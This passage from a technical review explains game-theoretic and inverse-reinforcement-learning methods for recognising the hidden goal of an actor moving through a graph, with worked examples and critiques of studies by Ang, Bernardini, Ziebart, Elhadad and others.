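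In equilibrium the actor always reaches its target. If it never arrived, an observer who protected one of n targets at random would gain d + q/n per step on average, and the total would grow without limit. The actor therefore receives u exactly once, whichever route it takes, so u doesn't affect the choice of route and the examples below leave it out.

### A direct route and a shared route

A small invented game shows why the actor might choose a longer route. The actor moves along a directed graph, cannot go back, and is equally likely to be heading for target X or target Y. Each target has a direct route of three steps, and the first step reveals which target the actor is heading for. The actor can also take a four-step route that is the same for both targets until the last step.

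| Step | Observer's expected gain, direct route | Observer's expected gain, shared route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | q/2 + d | q/2 + d |
| 2 | q + d | q/2 + d |
| 3 | q + d | q/2 + d |
| 4 | – | q/2 + d |
| **Total** | **2.5q + 3d** | **2q + 4d** |

The observer earns only q/2 on the step that reveals the target, because it must choose what to protect before seeing that step. It then knows the target for the remaining two steps on the direct route, whereas it has to guess all four times on the shared route.

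The actor minimizes the total, so it takes the shared route when d is below q/2. With q = 10 and d = 1, the total is 28 on the direct route and 24 on the shared route. If d rises to 6, the totals are 43 and 44, so the actor takes the direct route.

The shared route hides the target, and keeps the posterior at 1/2, only if actors with either target would take it. If actors heading for Y always took the direct route, the first step onto the shared route would reveal that the target was X, and an observer who understood this would gain 3.5q + 4d, or 39 with the same numbers.

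### Solving the game with a linear program

In general, a strategy for this game has to specify an action for every history of moves, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the game. Ang and colleagues therefore restrict both players to stationary strategies. The observer's choice depends only on the actor's current position, and the actor's choice depends on its position and target.

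Only the actor controls how the state changes, so this is a single-controller game. Ang and colleagues took an existing linear program for such games, in which both players know everything, and adapted it to a hidden target. A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints, and standard software solves it efficiently.

The variable f<sub>i</sub>(s) is the probability that the observer protects target i when the actor is in position s. V(G, s) is the observer's expected gain from that point on if the true target is G. The program is

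maximise Σ P(G) V(G, s₀), subject to

1. V(G, s) ≤ Σ r(s, i, j, G) f<sub>i</sub>(s) + V(G, j), for every target G, every position s except G, and every move from s to a neighbour j;
2. V(G, G) = 0, for every target G;
3. Σ f<sub>i</sub>(s) = 1, for every position s;
4. f<sub>i</sub>(s) ≥ 0, for every position s and target i.

The objective is the observer's expected gain from the starting position s₀, averaged over the prior. The first constraint represents the actor's choice. Its right-hand side is the observer's expected reward for one move plus the observer's expected gain afterwards. V(G, s) can't exceed this amount for any available move, including the actor's best one. The second constraint ends the game on arrival, and the last two make the observer's choices proper probabilities.

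Without u, the first constraint simplifies to

V(G, s) ≤ d + q f<sub>G</sub>(s) + V(G, j).

The values V depend on the target G, but the probabilities f don't, because the observer doesn't know the target. So the observer has to find one set of probabilities that works reasonably well against every possible target. If f could depend on G, the observer would always protect the right target, and the actor could do no better than take a shortest path.

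In the two-route game with q = 10 and d = 1, the observer protects each target half the time at the start and along the shared route, and gains 6 per step on average. After the first step of the direct route, the observer knows the target and gains 11 per step. At the start, the direct move therefore gives the constraint V ≤ 6 + 22, and the shared move gives V ≤ 6 + 18. The second constraint is tighter, so the value is 24.

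The program's size grows only polynomially with the graph. For the 5-by-5 grid of the running example, with three targets, the program has 75 values V, 75 probabilities f and 232 constraints of the first kind.

### Reading the actor's strategy from the dual

The program above gives the observer's strategy, and its dual, which has the same optimal value, gives the actor's. The dual's main variable, λ<sub>G</sub>(s, j), is the probability that the target is G and the actor makes the move from s to j. The dual is

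minimise Σ t(s), subject to

1. t(s) ≥ Σ λ<sub>G</sub>(s, j) r(s, i, j, G), for every position s and every target i that the observer could protect;
2. for each target G, the total λ<sub>G</sub> out of any position except G equals the total into it, plus P(G) at the start;
3. λ<sub>G</sub>(s, j) ≥ 0.

The variable t(s) is the part of the observer's expected gain earned while the actor is in s. The first constraint accounts for the observer's best choice there. The second is a conservation rule, which requires an actor that enters a position to leave it unless that position is its goal. Dividing λ<sub>G</sub>(s, j) by the total λ<sub>G</sub> out of s gives the actor's strategy.

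The dual also shows how the actor hides. Let n<sub>G</sub>(s) be the total λ<sub>G</sub> out of s, which we can think of as the traffic through s towards G. Without u, the smallest allowed value is

t(s) = d Σ n<sub>G</sub>(s) + q max n<sub>G</sub>(s),

where both the sum and the maximum run over the targets. The observer protects the target with the most traffic, and traffic towards the other targets earns it only d. The actor therefore benefits when routes to different targets pass through the same positions in equal amounts. On the shared route, half the traffic goes to each target, so every position contributes 1 + 5 = 6 and the four positions contribute 24.

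The posterior for G given the actor's current position is n<sub>G</sub>(s) / Σ n<sub>G′</sub>(s), so the solution that gives the strategies also gives the posterior.

### Choosing which moves to block

In the design version of the game, the observer can block up to K moves before the actor starts. Ang and colleagues add a term to the first constraint of the observer's program:

V(G, s) ≤ Σ r(s, i, j, G) f<sub>i</sub>(s) + V(G, j) + M z(s, j).

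The variable z(s, j) is 1 if the observer blocks the move from s to j and 0 otherwise, and the observer can block at most K moves. M is the actor's penalty for making a blocked move. If M is very large, the actor never makes a blocked move. Because z must be 0 or 1, this is a mixed-integer program, which can take exponentially longer to solve than an ordinary linear program.

Ang and colleagues also propose a faster, greedy method. It solves the linear program without blocks and, for each move, adds up λ<sub>G</sub>(s, j) over the targets. This sum is the probability that the actor makes the move, so it is also the rate at which the observer's gain would rise with a small penalty on that move. The method blocks the move with the largest sum, solves the program again and repeats until it has placed K blocks.

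The estimate can be far too high for a large penalty. In the two-route game, the actor is certain to make the first move of the shared route, so a penalty of 1 raises the observer's gain from 24 to 25. For a penalty of 10, the estimated gain is 34, but the actor switches to the direct route once the penalty passes 4, and the actual gain stays at 28. Solving the program again after each block accounts for such changes and gave much better results than choosing all K moves at once.

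The two-route game also shows why a guard might want a measure other than worst-case distinctiveness (wcd). An actor who always takes a shortest path reveals its target on the first step, so the wcd is 0 and a designer who relies on it would change nothing. But blocking the shared route earns the observer 4 points against a strategic actor.

On a sample grid with two equally likely targets, Ang and colleagues set q to 10 and both d and u to 0. The observer could place three blocks, each with a penalty of 10. The observer's expected gain was 30.0 without blocks, 40.0 with the greedy method and 43.3 with the exact program. The greedy method therefore achieved three-quarters of the possible improvement.

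They then averaged results over 1,000 grids with random starting positions, targets and priors. On 6-by-6 grids with two blocks, the exact program's running time rose exponentially with the number of targets, while the greedy method's rose only slowly. Both were much slower on larger grids. The gains from the two methods were similar on average.

As K increased, the greedy method became slower than the exact program, probably because it solves a new linear program after every block. It therefore saves the most time when there are many targets and few blocks.

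These experiments compare two ways of solving the same model, so they don't show how well the model describes real intruders. They also set d, the penalty per step, to 0. This removes part of the trade-off, because the actor's only reason to hurry is then to reduce the time during which the observer might be protecting its target.

### An observer who forgets the path

A stationary observer ignores how the actor reached its current position. Ang and colleagues argue that the position contains much of the relevant information, so stationary strategies should at least be good approximations. They leave open whether the observer always has an optimal stationary strategy.

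A small invented graph shows that it doesn't. The targets X and Y are equally likely, with q = 10 and d = 1. The actor can make these moves:

| From | To |
|---|---|
| Start | A or B |
| A | Y or M |
| B | X or M |
| M | X or Y |

An actor heading for X can go through B in two steps, or go the wrong way to A and reach X through M in three. When the actor is at the start or at M, the best stationary observer protects each target half the time. When the actor is at A or B, it protects the target one step away 80% of the time. An observer with memory can do better. When the actor is at A, this observer protects Y. If the actor then continues to M, the observer protects X, because an actor heading for Y would have gone straight there. If the actor goes through B instead, the observer protects X first and switches to Y if the actor continues to M.

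| Route to X | Gain of best stationary observer | Gain of observer with a memory |
|---|---|---|
| Start, B, X | 15 | 17 |
| Start, A, M, X | 15 | 18 |

The results for Y are the same with A and B exchanged. The observer with a memory therefore guarantees an expected gain of at least 17. No stationary observer can guarantee more than 15, because the actor can take each route half the time, which makes both targets equally likely at A, B and M.

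The observer is still guaranteed at least the linear program's value, even against an actor who uses its full history. Ang and colleagues prove that an actor facing a stationary observer gains nothing by basing its choices on the past. Once f is fixed, each move from s costs an actor with target G exactly d + q f<sub>G</sub>(s), so the actor only has to find a shortest path with these costs.

Other work on zero-sum games suggests how much memory the players need. *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2017) covers games in which the better-informed player controls the state. The less-informed player has to remember the other's actions but not its own. The linear program for finding the strategies still grows exponentially with the number of stages. With four moves from every cell, there are about a million ten-step paths. *Zero-sum Stochastic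 Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019) proves that a player with complete information has an equilibrium strategy based on the belief that follows from what both players have seen.

Sometimes a single number is enough memory. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, solve a similar game with two candidate goals. Their observer sees each step before deciding which goal to protect, and gains the length of the step if it chooses the right one. Let c be the shortest distance from the more likely goal that the actor has reached so far. The observer protects that goal with probability

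(reduction in c) / (length of the step),

and otherwise protects the other goal. On a grid, where every step has length 1, the observer protects the more likely goal whenever the actor comes closer to it than ever before.

Suppose the actor on the running grid is heading for C5 with probability 0.6 or B1 with probability 0.4. C5 is four steps from the start, and an actor going there loses 4 points on any route that avoids B1, whatever its length. An actor going to B1 does best by first moving up twice. Both steps bring it closer to C5, so the observer protects the wrong goal. The actor then loses 3 points on the rest of the way, compared with 5 if the observer had known its goal.

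In equilibrium, the actor going to C5 also starts with two moves up, so those moves reveal nothing about the goal. The observer's expected gain is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6, compared with 4.4 if it knew the goal. If the actor steps back from C3 to D3 and then moves up again, the observer doesn't protect C5 the second time, because the actor has made no new progress. A rule based only on the latest move would treat both moves up the same way.

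Rostobaya and colleagues tested the strategies on 20-by-20 grids, using 200 random layouts for each density of obstacles. Against the equilibrium observer, the equilibrium routes worked best, followed by routes that kept both goals plausible and then routes that exaggerated a move towards the false goal. Adding obstacles reduced the average benefit of hiding the goal but made it vary more, since obstacles can either keep the routes together or force them apart early. The method assumes that there are only two goals and that moves always have the expected outcome.

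### Committing to one target

Ang's observer can correct a wrong guess on the next step, but real defenders often can't, for example because troops need time to reach a threatened location. Bernardini and colleagues call this problem time-sensitive goal recognition. Their observer chooses how long to watch the actor, then commits permanently to one target.

Let p(x) be the probability that the defence succeeds if the actor still has distance x to travel when the observer commits. The observer's reward is p(x) if it chooses the right target and 0 otherwise. Its strategy specifies, for every path the actor might take, when to commit and to which target. Because the decision depends on the whole path so far, the observer doesn't have the memory problem of a stationary strategy.

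In their worked example there are two equally likely targets. Each has a short route of length 3, which reveals the target after a distance of 1. Each also has a longer route of length 4. The longer routes share their first half, and the actor reveals its target only when it has a distance of 1 left. With p(x) = x/4, the observer's expected rewards are:

| | Actor takes short route | Actor takes longer route |
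|---|---|---|
| **Observer commits at the start** | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| **Observer waits** | 0.5 | 0.25 |

At the start, the observer has a 1/2 chance of choosing the right target. If it waits and the actor takes a short route, the observer becomes certain of the target but has less time. If the actor takes a longer route, the observer can guess halfway or wait until it is certain, and either choice gives 0.25.

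Neither player should be predictable. The observer would wait if the actor always took the short route, and would commit at once if the actor always took the longer one. In equilibrium, the actor takes the short route with probability 2/3, and the observer commits at the start with the same probability. The observer's expected reward is 5/12, or about 0.42.

The result changes if the defence is certain to succeed at any distance of 3 or more, with p(x) = x/3 below that. Committing at the start now gives the observer 0.5 against either route, and in equilibrium the observer always commits then. The actor takes the longer route at least half the time, because the short route now leaves the observer enough time. Since the observer makes no use of the actor's behaviour, goal recognition contributes nothing to the defence in this case.

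### Finding the time to commit

Larger problems have too many strategies to list. Fictitious play avoids listing them because it only requires calculating each player's best response to the other's past choices. In zero-sum games, the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium.

The actor's best response is easy to find. For each target, it chooses the path on which the observer has the lowest expected chance of success. The observer has to solve an optimal stopping problem, weighing the value of acting now against the value of waiting. Write α for the path so far and α′ for the same path with one more step. The best expected reward from α onwards is

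W(α) = max { max<sub>G</sub> P(G | α) E[p(x) | G, α], Σ P(α′ | α) W(α′) }.

The first term is the reward for committing now to the best target. E[p(x) | G, α] is the average chance of a successful defence if the target is G. The second term is the expected reward for waiting one more step. The observer starts with complete paths, where waiting is impossible, and works backwards.

The best target to protect isn't always the most probable one. Suppose p(x) = x/4, and the actor is heading for a target at distance 1 with probability 0.6 or one at distance 3 with probability 0.4. Protecting the nearer target gives an expected reward of 0.15, while protecting the farther one gives 0.3.

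Bernardini and colleagues tested the method on a 30-by-30 grid and a 256-by-256 map of part of Shanghai, with two to five targets. They ran 200 random problems for each setting and compared the equilibrium strategy with two simpler ones. One commits at the start to the farthest target, and the other commits to a target once the actor's distance to it has fallen to half of what it was at the start. The equilibrium strategy earned more on average than either, and its advantage grew with the number of targets. Running time on the open grid rose roughly in proportion to the number of targets.

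The tests are weaker evidence about deceptive actors than they may appear. Neither of the simpler strategies uses a posterior, so the comparison doesn't show how much the game adds to a good probabilistic recogniser. The researchers also limited the actor to a thousand paths per target, generated by Yen's algorithm, which lists the shortest paths first. On an open grid, a target ten rows and ten columns away has 184,756 shortest paths, so the list would be full before it included a single detour. The actor could then choose among the shortest paths but could not take a longer one to mislead the observer.

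### Games in which the defender has a secret

*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual roles by giving the defender information to hide. The defender knows which of several assets is real, and an intruder tries to infer this from where the defender sends resources. The defender can send some resources to a decoy to mislead the intruder, but those resources then don't protect the real asset.

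One solved example used a 4-by-4 grid and two assets, with prior probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 of being the real one. The defender gained 1 point for each step on which it supported the real asset and lost 25 if the intruder reached it. The defender's expected score was −20.6 if the intruder knew which asset was real and −16.68 if it didn't, an improvement of 19%.

The defender achieves this with a small amount of deception at the right time. On the first step, it supports the decoy with probability 0.29 when the less likely asset is real, and with probability 0.16 when the more likely asset is real. If the intruder sees support for the less likely asset, its probability that this asset is real rises from 0.2 to 0.53. At a later fork, this belief makes both directions equally good for the intruder, so what it has seen doesn't help it choose.

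A defender who always supported the real asset would also score −16.68 against the equilibrium intruder. But an intruder who knew this could identify the asset after one step and reduce the defender's score to −20.6. Mixing in some deception protects the defender from an intruder who has learned how it behaves.

Pan and colleagues compute these strategies with a linear program that includes every possible history, so it avoids the loss from stationary strategies. It also allows more than two assets, but it can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and the example was limited to ten steps.

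In *Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika, 2026), the actor hides its destination, and the observer hides which roads it can make more costly to use. Unlike the actor in the interdiction program, this actor considers what its moves reveal.

Their algorithm starts with one simple strategy for each player and solves the game restricted to those strategies. It then adds each player's best response in the full game and solves the larger restricted game. It repeats this until neither player could gain more than a small chosen amount by switching strategies. An actor that wandered forever would make the game infinite, so the researchers choose starting strategies that guarantee an end. The actor's starting strategy is a shortest path calculated as if every road had its highest possible cost.

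In an example where only the actor had a secret, hiding the destination reduced its expected travel cost from 19.6 to 14.51. An actor going to the more likely destination had an 89% chance of taking the route that would be best if its destination were known. For the less likely destination, the chance was only 19%. Otherwise, the actor moved as if it were going to the other destination until the two routes had to diverge. The observer therefore had to choose which roads to obstruct before it knew where the actor was going.

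In another example, the researchers calculated the actor's expected cost with and without each secret:

| | Observer's abilities known | Observer's abilities hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor's destination known** | 18.76 | 20.3 |
| **Actor's destination hidden** | 14.7 | 18.41 |

Hiding the destination saves the actor 22% when it knows the observer's abilities, but only 9% when it doesn't. An actor that is unsure which roads the observer can obstruct must choose its route partly to avoid the worst obstructions, which leaves it less freedom to disguise where it is going.

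## Learning the actor's reward from recorded behaviour

Most of the methods so far require a modeller to specify the reward for each of the actor's steps. A modeller can measure distances on a map, but real actors also have preferences that the modeller has left out. A taxi driver may avoid sharp turns, and a walker may accept a longer route because it goes through a park. An observer with records of past trips can estimate these preferences instead of guessing them.

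Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward function that best explains recorded behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace IRL to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell, and show that economists use closely related mathematics to infer people's preferences from their choices over time. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The model's recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. It recommends routes to a known destination, but an observer can use the same kind of model to infer an unknown one.

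### Maximum-entropy IRL

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes a path by its features, such as the miles of motorway and the number of left turns. The list f(ζ) gives the feature counts of path ζ, and the list θ gives one weight per feature. The reward of the path is θ · f(ζ), the sum of the counts, each multiplied by its weight. The learner is given the features and has to find the weights.

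A natural requirement is that the model's paths should have the same average feature counts as the recorded ones. Many probability distributions over paths meet it, so Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference among paths beyond what the feature counts require. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

P(ζ | G) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z<sub>G</sub>,

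where Z<sub>G</sub> is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all paths to goal G. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.72 times as likely.

The learner chooses the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. The logarithm of a path's probability is θ · f(ζ) − log Z<sub>G</sub>. Its slope with respect to θ is

f(ζ) − Σ P(ζ′ | G) f(ζ′),

or the observed feature counts minus the counts the model expects. If drivers in the records use more motorway than the model predicts, the learner raises the weight on motorways. It stops when the two counts agree. There are no misleading local peaks on the way, so a simple gradient method finds the best weights.

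### A preference for the park

A walker leaves home for either a shop or a library, which the observer initially considers equally likely. The shop is 5 steps away by street and 6 through the park. The library is 7 steps by street and 5 through the park. Each step has a reward of −1. The observer sees the walker enter the park.

Under this plain cost model, an actor going to the shop takes the park with probability e<sup>−6</sup> / (e<sup>−5</sup> + e<sup>−6</sup>) = 0.27, and an actor going to the library takes it with probability 0.88. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior probability of 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.88) = 0.23 for the shop.

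Suppose the observer has records of ten earlier trips to the shop, eight of which went through the park. The learner keeps the penalty of 1 per step and adds one feature, whether the route goes through the park. The weight on this feature is a bonus b, which starts at zero.

| Park bonus b | Expected share of shop trips through the park | Observed minus expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
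| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 2.39 | 0.80 | 0 |

The learned bonus is 1 + log 4, or about 2.39. It also raises the probability that an actor going to the library takes the park, from 0.88 to 0.99. The posterior for the shop becomes 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.99) = 0.45. Entering the park is therefore weak evidence of where this walker is going, though without the records the observer would have been fairly confident of the library.

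The posterior would be 0.42 with seven park trips out of ten and 0.48 with nine, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact count. But if all ten trips had gone through the park, no finite bonus would match the records. Learners therefore often add a regulariser, a term in the training objective that here keeps the weights from growing too large.

The records contain no trips to the library, but the observer could still revise its prediction for such trips because it assumed that the walker likes the park equally whatever the destination. Ziebart and colleagues likewise assume that taxi drivers' preferences do not depend on where they are going, which lets them learn a single set of weights from trips to many places.

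### From weights to a posterior

A real road network has far too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the goal, calculating for each state s the sum Z<sub>G</sub>(s) of exp(θ · f) over all paths from s to G. The probability of an action in s is the share of Z<sub>G</sub>(s) that comes from paths starting with that action. These probabilities form the policy π<sub>G</sub>, and multiplying them along the observed path gives P(O | G).

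Most of the terms cancel in the product. If the actor started at A and has reached B, then

P(G | O) ∝ P(G) × Z<sub>G</sub>(B) / Z<sub>G</sub>(A).

The reward for the part of the route already travelled cancels, as the cost did in Masters and Sardina's shortcut for route-finding, but the calculation here sums over all routes instead of using only the cheapest one.

This matters when goals have different numbers of good routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a goal. One leaves by the first road, while the other two share a second road and split later. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a probability of 1/3, so the actor takes the second road with probability 2/3. Baker and colleagues' noisily rational actor compares only the best continuation after each action, so it takes each road with probability 1/2. For the same reason, an observer who counts shortest paths learns a little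 about the goal from a first move up on the running grid, but one who compares only the best plans learns nothing.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. They described the road network's more than 300,000 segments using 22 features based on road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403, given the start and destination. The predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route and 77.3% for a learned model based on the noisily rational actor. Most of the gain over the fastest-route model therefore came from learning the drivers' preferences rather than from the choice between the two models of random behaviour.

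They also predicted which of five destinations a driver was heading for. In one example, a driver starts westward, which is a very inefficient way to reach any of the three eastern destinations. The posterior is then split between the other two, mainly according to how often drivers went to each.

When actions have random outcomes, the exact formula is usually too hard to compute, and the approximation Ziebart and colleagues use assumes that randomness has little effect on the actor's choices. The weights they learned describe the 25 drivers collectively, so an observer of one driver with unusual habits would need that driver's own records.

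### People steering an actor through Chicago

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Human Behavior Modeling for Goal Recognition* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2018) uses maximum-entropy IRL in a goal recogniser for network interdiction. The experiments used the Chicago road map from the earlier interdiction experiments, but replaced the simulated actor with people who steered through the network in a game-like environment. Everyone started from the same place and headed for one of three destinations.

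The reward has three features: the distance to the goal and the actor's x and y coordinates. The researchers learn separate weights for each destination, calculate a Q-function from the reward, and turn it into a policy that gives better moves a higher probability. A particle filter then tracks the goal, now with 600 guesses and again with one sighting in five missing. When the observer blocks a road, the program recalculates the policy for the changed network.

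The test data contained 100 traces averaging about 21 steps, and in about 19% of them the person changed destination on the way. In one such trace, the person switched from the first destination to the third at step 8, and the recogniser's estimate soon switched too. The learned policies matched the test traces with a precision of 0.93, 0.88 and 0.89 for the three destinations.

These figures are encouraging for real human behaviour, but the comparison behind them is weak. Zeng and colleagues compared the learned model only with two models whose weights they had set by hand. One gives distance a weight of 0.1 and each coordinate a weight of 1, so it seems to describe someone drawn more to a corner of the map than to a destination. The learned model recognised goals better than both hand-weighted models and led to longer routes for the actor after interdiction. A shortest-path model would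 have been a harder test, because an observer without records would use one.

The published weight on distance for the third destination is 0.8867, the same as the precision in that row, which may be a misprint. All three weights on distance are positive. Read literally, they would reward the actor for staying far from its goal, so the program presumably counts distance as negative.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that a reward based on features can carry over to other maps. That is plausible for distance, but a preference for high x coordinates in Chicago does not predict behaviour in another city. Features such as road type, which Ziebart and colleagues used, are more likely to transfer.

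### Training for the goal instead of the path

Maximum-entropy IRL chooses the weights that best predict whole paths, but an observer wants to know the goal. With limited data, a learner may improve its path predictions in ways that don't help it recognise the goal. For example, if a walker always stops at the same bench, whatever the destination, learning to predict the stop raises the probability the model assigns to the path but leaves the posterior over goals unchanged. This mismatch would not matter with perfect data, because the true path probabilities give the true posterior.

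Gaurav and Ziebart (2019), in *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*, therefore train the weights to maximise the posterior of the true goal. For a partial path O with true goal G, the slope they follow is

∇ log P(G | O) = ∇ log P(O | G) − Σ P(G′ | O) ∇ log P(O | G′).

The first term makes the observed steps more probable under the true goal. The sum makes them less probable under every candidate goal, in proportion to that goal's current posterior, so training concentrates on the goals that the model still confuses with the true one. A change that raises the likelihood equally for all goals, such as learning about the bench, has no effect.

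The drawback is that the objective can now have several local peaks. Gaurav and Ziebart start from the weights that ordinary maximum-entropy IRL finds, so that training can only improve the fit to the goals in the training data. They also tried starting from zero and from random weights, and all three gave very similar results.

The main test used records of 18 people pointing a robot's arm at hanging balls by moving their own arms. The experimenters moved the balls between training and testing, so the weights had to work for new goal positions. The table gives the percentage of movements for which each method identified the right ball.

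| Share of the movement seen | Nearest ball | Trained on paths | Trained on goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.4 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| 40% | 28.6 | 28.6 | 35.7 |
| 60% | 58.6 | 64.3 | 92.8 |
| 80% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The new training helps most in the middle of the movement, because early on no method has much evidence to use, and by the end the nearest ball is always the right one.

On a second dataset, of people doing everyday tasks such as making cereal, accuracy after 40% of the movement rose from 82.5% to 86.4%. But macro recall, the average across classes of the share of cases recognised correctly, fell from 91.4% to 81.0%. Since overall accuracy rose, the new method probably did worse on some of the rarer classes. An observer who cares most about a rare goal, such as an attack, might prefer the older training method.

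### Copying imperfect behaviour

If the observer only needs a policy for each goal, it can also copy the recorded behaviour without learning a reward. Elhadad and colleagues use this method, called imitation learning, in their park example. Their system, GRAIL, learns one policy per candidate goal from demonstrations. The demonstrations can be inefficient, as long as the actor is inefficient in the same way when the observer later tries to recognise its goal.

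The policies were trained in three ways. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the state. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains the policy against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) works similarly but also learns a reward function. Behavioural cloning needs only the recordings, while the other two also need a simulator to run the policy during training.

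GRAIL compares the observed actions with those each policy predicts, and selects the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared difference. This requires no planning and is very fast. However, it only ranks the goals and does not give a posterior, so an observer who has to weigh the risk of a wrong guess would need to convert the scores into probabilities.

The researchers first compared GRAIL with GRAQL on a version of the park example, a 9-by-9 grid with two goals. The simulated actor always went north and then east to one goal, and east and then south to the other. GRAQL learns a Q-function for each goal by trial and error, without demonstrations. They scored both recognisers by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect recognition. With 20% to 40% of the path observed, all three versions of GRAIL scored 1, while GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5. GRAQL did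 no better than chance because a start to the east is equally efficient for both goals.

In the next experiment, the actor made useless turns on the spot before every action but otherwise kept to its path. The table gives the F1 scores for this actor and an efficient one, with six candidate goals, after 10% or 30% of the path.

| Method | Turning actor, 10% | Turning actor, 30% | Efficient actor, 10% | Efficient actor, 30% |
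|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAQL | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| GRAIL with behavioural cloning | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| GRAIL with GAIL | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| GRAIL with AIRL | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

Demonstrations help a lot when the actor has an odd habit but less when it is efficient, in which case behavioural cloning does worse than GRAQL. Even for an inefficient actor, imitation isn't always better. With two goals and 10% of the turning actor's path, GRAQL scored 0.83, while the versions with GAIL and AIRL scored 0.57 and 0.53.

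The scores are also uncertain because the researchers had only ten paths per goal and used seven of them for training. In the longer version of the paper by Elhadad and colleagues, the 95% confidence intervals for the turning actor at 30% overlap slightly, running from 0.38 to 0.76 for GRAQL and from 0.71 to 0.96 for behavioural cloning.

Another test used a simulated robot arm reaching for one of four targets, with 150 training demonstrations per target. The recogniser received just 2% of each movement. The baseline was DRACO, which trains a neural-network policy for each goal by reinforcement learning. When the researchers added random noise to the arm's actions, behavioural cloning scored highest, and GRAIL's advantage over DRACO reached about 0.4. For movements without noise, the paper's introduction describes GRAIL as equal to DRACO or slightly worse, but its results section reports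 that all three versions of GRAIL did better.

Training was also fast. On the grid, behavioural cloning took about 5 seconds per goal, GAIL 60, AIRL 240 and GRAQL 300. These times exclude collecting demonstrations, which could easily take most of the effort when the actors are human.

All the habits in these experiments were artificial, and the actor had the same habit in training and testing. The results show that GRAIL can exploit a stable habit once it has examples, but not how stable people's habits are or how many examples of a real person's behaviour the observer would need.

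### When several rewards explain the same behaviour

AIRL was the only version of GRAIL that learned a reward. In the two grid experiments with up to six goals, it scored below GAIL in all 18 combinations of actor, number of goals and share of the path. There is a theoretical reason to expect no advantage from the reward in such tests. Ziebart and colleagues call recovering an actor's exact reward an ill-posed problem, because many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. Even a reward of zero everywhere makes that behaviour optimal, because every action is then equally good.

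Adding some randomness to the actor's choices removes the trivial cases but not the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an actor who maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, with a factor λ that sets the size of the bonus. They prove that a policy π is optimal for exactly the rewards of the form

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

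where v can assign any number to each state. In effect, the learner can't tell whether the actor took a step for its immediate reward or for what it made possible later. On the 5-by-5 grid, with 80 possible moves, a reward function consists of 80 numbers. The policy determines 55 of them, since the probabilities in each of the 25 cells must add up to one, and the other 25 remain free.

This ambiguity does not affect goal recognition if the environment stays the same. The likelihood P(O | G) depends only on the policy, and all these rewards lead to the same policy, so they give the same posterior. In that case, learning the policy directly from the recorded behaviour would work just as well as learning a reward.

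The ambiguity matters when the observer uses the reward to predict behaviour it has no records of, either because the environment has changed or because there is a new candidate goal. The walker may have taken the park route on eight of the ten trips because they like the park, or because they dislike a busy crossing that lies only on the street route to the shop. A park bonus of 2.39 and a crossing penalty of 2.39 fit the shop records equally well. Suppose a new footpath shortens the street route to the library from 7 steps to 4. The table gives the posterior probability that the goal is the shop after the walker enters the park.

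| Explanation of the records | Before the footpath opens | After the footpath opens |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the park | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Dislikes the crossing | 0.48 | 0.75 |

Before the change, the observer hardly needs to know which explanation is right. Afterwards, someone who dislikes the crossing would usually take the footpath to the library, so entering the park becomes good evidence for the shop. The same difficulty arises whenever the observer blocks a road and Zeng and colleagues' recogniser calculates a new policy from the old reward. It would also arise if a designer used a learned reward to predict how people would move through a redesigned building.

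More records from the same environment may not show whether the actor likes the park or dislikes the crossing. Before the footpath opens, someone who likes the park would go through it on 99% of library trips, and someone who dislikes the crossing would do so on 88%. If the actor dislikes the crossing, there is still a 28% chance that ten library trips would all go through the park. After the footpath opens, the percentages fall to 80% and 27%, so a few trips would probably be enough to distinguish the two explanations. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that records from two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, as long as the actor's reward is the same in both.

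Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which environments a learner should choose for demonstrations. Their program tracks which parts of the reward are still uncertain and requests the next demonstration in the environment where it would reduce that uncertainty most. They tested it on sets of ten random environments with 20 states each. When all ten revealed the same information about the reward, imitation and reward learning did about equally well. As the environments became more varied, methods trained in only one of them stopped improving, however many demonstrations they received.

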